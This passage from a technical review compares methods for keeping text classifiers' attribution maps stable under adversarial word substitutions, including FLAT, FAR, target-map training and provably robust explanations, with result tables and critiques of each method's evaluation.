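The other three networks improved too. The IG correlation rose in all 32 combinations of network, dataset and attack, by 0.09 on average, whereas plain adversarial training left the average almost unchanged. Still, BERT with FLAT averaged 0.47 under IG, well below standard DeBERTa's 0.70, so the choice of network mattered more than the training method.

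FLAT's random masks may also contribute to the LIME gains, because they train the classifier on texts with words missing, and LIME queries it on such texts. A version with masks but no importance penalty would show how much the masks contribute, but Chen and Ji report no correlations for one.

Some of the gain may also come from averaging over both texts whose predicted class changed under attack and texts whose class stayed the same. Suppose, as before, that the correlation is 0.6 when the class stays the same and 0.3 when it changes. On IMDB, FLAT raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 3.84% to 28.35%, which alone would add 0.07 to the average, nearly the whole gain of 0.08. On SST-2, the same calculation accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.09 gain.

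But the change in averages can't explain FLAT's lead over plain adversarial training. On AG News under TextFooler, BERT's accuracy was similar with FLAT (32.29%) and plain adversarial training (30.67%), but the correlations were 0.45 and 0.25. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) avoids the problem by including a separate stability measure for texts whose predicted label did not change. Applying that rule to FLAT would give a cleaner estimate.

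FLAT's tests reuse the attack from training, so the correlations don't show whether the maps would stay stable under a different one. Chen and Ji ran six other attacks on SST-2 models trained with TextFooler examples, but they measured only accuracy. BERT's accuracy rose under all six. It went from 0.86% to 5.29% under Clare, which takes substitutes from a masked language model, and from 35.31% to 37.56% under BAE, which can also insert words. Oddly, the CNN trained on TextFooler examples reached 42.56% under PWWS, while the CNN trained on PWWS examples reached only 14.83%. Large differences between single runs are a likely reason, and could also affect the correlations.

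### FAR: penalising changes in the map

FAR uses the min-max structure of adversarial training but includes the attribution map $A$ in both steps. The search looks for a text that raises the classification loss, changes the map, or does both:

$$s_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\max_{\tilde{s} \in N(s)} \Big[ (1-\gamma)\, L\big(F_\theta(\tilde{s}), y\big) + \gamma\, d\big(A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\big) \Big]$$

Training then adjusts the classifier to lower the same two quantities:

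$$\min_\theta \sum_s \Big[ (1-\delta)\, L\big(F_\theta(s_{\mathrm{adv}}), y\big) + \delta\, d\big(A(s_{\mathrm{adv}}), A(s)\big) \Big]$$

The constants $\gamma$ and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, set the weight of the map in each step. Ivankay and colleagues used IG maps, cosine distance for $d$, and their DARE attack for the search. They dropped the attack's requirement that the predicted class stay the same. IG contains the classifier's gradient, so lowering $d$ means changing how the gradient varies between neighbouring texts. Plain adversarial training does not directly limit this curvature.

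The table compares standard classifiers with FAR-trained ones under DARE. It gives the cosine similarity between original and altered maps, with the robustness constant $r(s)$ in brackets. A lower $r(s)$ is better.

| Method | Cancer abstracts | Drug reviews |
|---|---|---|
| IG (used in training) | 0.06 → 0.65 (2.2 → 0.8) | 0.48 → 0.86 (3.3 → 0.8) |
| DeepLIFT | −0.09 → 0.24 (2.6 → 1.6) | 0.25 → 0.77 (4.1 → 1.2) |
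| Gradient saliency | 0.67 → 0.84 (0.76 → 0.35) | 0.89 → 0.93 (0.69 → 0.35) |
| Attention | 0.66 → 0.86 (0.77 → 0.3) | 0.72 → 0.86 (2.1 → 0.73) |

The gains extend to three attribution methods that FAR did not train on. Plain adversarial training had reached only 0.49 for IG on drug reviews. In the same setting, FAR reduces the distance between the maps from 0.26 to 0.07, while the distance between the texts rises only from 0.08 to 0.10. Most of the fall in the robustness constant therefore comes from the steadier map.

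Ivankay and colleagues list $\gamma = 0.85$ for cancer abstracts but $\gamma = 0$ for drug reviews. If their code follows the printed formula, the search on drug reviews did not use the map and looked only for texts that raised the classification loss, much as A2T does. The large gain on these reviews would then come from the penalty in the training step, which had a weight of 0.7.

On cancer abstracts, the FAR model had steadier maps but classified less accurately. F1 on unaltered text fell from 0.82 to 0.73, compared with 0.78 for plain adversarial training. Precision fell from 0.78 to 0.62 while recall stayed about the same, so it assigned more wrong labels. On drug reviews, F1 rose from 0.90 to 0.92.

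### The computing cost

A search that includes the map has to compute a new one for every substitute it tries. In a 200-word abstract, DARE may replace ten words and tries five substitutes for each, so it computes about 50 maps. With 20 IG steps per map, a single adversarial text takes about 1,000 forward and backward passes. A search that uses only the classification loss takes about 50 forward passes and one gradient computation.

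The training step also needs a lot of memory, because differentiating the map with respect to the weights requires storing the intermediate results of several passes. Ivankay and colleagues call this a bottleneck without data-centre GPUs such as the four Nvidia A100s they used. They trained FAR in batches of 4 and 8 texts, compared with 128 and 64 for the standard models. They give no FAR results for the long discharge summaries, probably because of the memory required.

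The small batches could also account for part of the gain, as with plain adversarial training. On cancer abstracts, the FAR model received about 19 times as many weight updates as the standard one, at the same learning rate.

FLAT takes much less computation because it doesn't produce attribution maps during training. Chen and Ji ran all their experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

### A map that never changes

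An attribution map that never changes, like the earlier one that always picks the first word, is perfectly stable but uninformative. FAR's penalty would be zero for a classifier with such a map, and FLAT's would be zero if every word had the same importance. In both methods, only the classification loss discourages this. It prevents a completely constant map as long as the classifier has to tell texts apart, but the map can still become less informative.

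A classifier can lower FAR's penalty by no longer responding to words that the attack may replace. DARE never replaces stop words, so a classifier that relied more on "but" and "not" would have steadier maps under this attack. Those maps could be faithful, but the classifier would be ignoring useful evidence. One of the published drug reviews may show this loss of sensitivity. A patient who rated a drug 3 or 4 out of 10 writes that a relative is "still vomiting" and fears "another failed med". Against the FAR model, DARE changed these phrases to "still awake" and "another antidepressant med", and the model remained fully confident in the low rating. Against the standard model, it changed "failed" to "new" along with two other words, and confidence dropped from 1.0 to 0.6. The edits differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the FAR model's steadiness may not be an improvement here.

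Another way is to give every word a similar positive score. If scores average $c$ and vary independently around that average with standard deviation $\sigma$, two unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{c^2}{c^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $c = 2.5\sigma$, this is 0.86, the same value FAR reached on drug reviews. Pearson correlation could be used to detect such maps, but Ivankay and colleagues used cosine similarity for both training and testing.

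Similarly, small scores can make a method look more stable than it is. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) inserted the same word into several similar texts and measured how much its score varied. ABELE, one of the methods it compared, appeared stable for adjectives partly because its scores were much smaller.

A faithfulness test could separate useful stability from these cases. Chen and Ji didn't run one, and they explicitly excluded the attribution method's reliability from their study. Ivankay and colleagues say they examined only robustness and assume the maps reflect the model to some extent. The test conditions also favor FAR more than they favored plain adversarial training, because FAR is trained and tested with the same attack as well as the same settings.

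Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, raise the same objection for images, where a stable map can still point to a misleading region. They add a second penalty that pulls the map towards a greyscale copy of the image, which has no counterpart in text. Their results are also a reason for caution about masking scores. Compared with standard training, comprehensiveness improved on seven of eight image collections but sufficiency got worse on seven, as one would expect if the classifier simply lost confidence whenever much of the image was missing.

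### Matching a map from elsewhere

One can also train a map to resemble a chosen target, rather than to stay the same. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* trains RoBERTa this way on requests to digital assistants and banks. The targets come partly from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The researchers give Llama the task and the full list of classes. Then, much as LIME does, they hide random words and fit a linear model to the probability of the correct class. Listing the classes should bring out the words that distinguish similar ones. For example, LIME might highlight "alarm" in a request to check an alarm, although "check" distinguishes it from a request to set one.

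They average these scores with LIME and IG scores, or take the largest, to get a target map $a^{*}$. RoBERTa then learns to classify while matching its own IG map $a$ to the target:

$$\min_\theta \; L + \beta\, \lVert a^{*} - a \rVert^2$$

The table gives results for Banking77 with all the training data. The measures are percentages, and the "IG only" targets come from an earlier copy of RoBERTa.

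| Target map | Accuracy | Accuracy on altered text | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.63 | 70.29 | 56.73 | 35.87 |
| IG only | 93.02 | 77.91 | 61.75 | 32.81 |
| Combined | 93.51 | 84.97 | 68.21 | 23.98 |

About half of the gain on altered text came from RoBERTa's own earlier maps, without help from the larger model. The altered texts also favour the method, because GPT-4o wrote them by adding or replacing keywords that the researchers chose with the same scoring method that supplied part of the target. Replacing "set" with "check" can change what a request means, in which case keeping the old label doesn't show robustness.

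Unlike FLAT and FAR, the experiment does not measure whether the maps are stable under attack. It tests faithfulness, which FLAT and FAR do not, but its masking tests compare differently trained models without a random baseline, so they are weak evidence of greater faithfulness.

The choice of target also matters. Li, He and colleagues tried several target maps for the guidance term in REGEX. With scaled attention as the explanation, sufficiency on SST (higher is better in their version) was 0.66 without a target, 0.68 with an IG map that combined each word's values using the L2 norm, and 0.47 with one that averaged them. These scores are also not corrected for random maps, but they suggest that training towards a poorly chosen map can be worse than using none.

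### Explanations with a guarantee

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, leave the classifier as it is and prove something about its explanation. Their explanation is a set of words $E$ rather than a list of scores. It is robust if the predicted class stays the same however the other words' vectors move within a permitted region:

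$$F(\tilde{s}) = F(s) \quad \text{for every } \tilde{s} \in N_E(s)$$

where $N_E(s)$ contains the altered versions of $s$ that leave the words in $E$ unchanged. For each word, the region is usually a box around the vectors of its nearest neighbours.

A constant rule such as "always pick the first word" fails this test whenever changes to the other words can flip the prediction. But the whole text always passes, because nothing is left to change. La Malfa and colleagues therefore look for the smallest robust set, or the cheapest if some words cost more than others. One of their algorithms works as follows:

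1. Propose a small set of words and ask a verification program whether it is robust.
2. If it isn't, the program returns an altered text that changes the prediction. Any robust set must contain at least one of the words altered there.
3. Find the smallest set that includes a word from every such counterexample, and repeat until the program proves a set robust.

The guarantee is much stronger than a high score on random tests. Anchors, a method that explains predictions with simple rules, had an average precision of 0.996 on SST film reviews for a fully connected network, so the prediction almost always stayed the same under random changes to the other words. Yet only 12.5% of these explanations were provably robust, and for a convolutional network, none were. The algorithm can also make such an explanation robust by adding the fewest words needed. A user can check for bias by forbidding certain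 words in the explanation. For one review, no robust explanation existed without proper names, so the prediction depended on them.

The guarantee holds only within the chosen region, and a large region makes the explanation useless. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", letting each vector move by 0.1 already forced the explanation to include every word. The experiments covered only 40 texts of up to 100 words and small networks without attention, so they do not show that the method would work for BERT.

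Two later approaches relax the guarantee. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) starts from a masked text that shows only the explanation and tests whether the prediction stays the same when up to $r$ more words are restored. Hard stability requires the prediction to stay the same for every choice of restored words, while soft stability is the share of choices for which it does. With a three-word explanation of a 20-word text and $r = 2$, there are 154 choices, including the choice to restore none. If only one of them changes the prediction, the explanation isn't hard-stable, but its soft stability is 99.4%.

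Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is intractable in general for ReLU networks, even approximately. They instead train the classifier itself to output a set. A second pass keeps that set and replaces the rest of the input with a mask, random values or the result of an adversarial attack. One loss term rewards keeping the original prediction, and another rewards small sets, since otherwise the classifier could best preserve its prediction by selecting the full input. The adversarial version brings La Malfa and colleagues' idea into training, but a failed attack does not prove that no other replacement would change the prediction.

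Proving that an explanation guarantees the prediction does not make the explanation stable. Suppose a classifier calls a two-word review positive when $\max(a, b)$ exceeds 1.5, where the words score $a = 2.0$ and $b = 1.9$, and permitted changes can lower each score as far as 1.0. Holding either word fixed keeps the prediction positive, but changing both words can flip it. Each word alone is therefore a robust explanation of the smallest possible size, and the algorithm may return one word before a synonym swap and the other after it.
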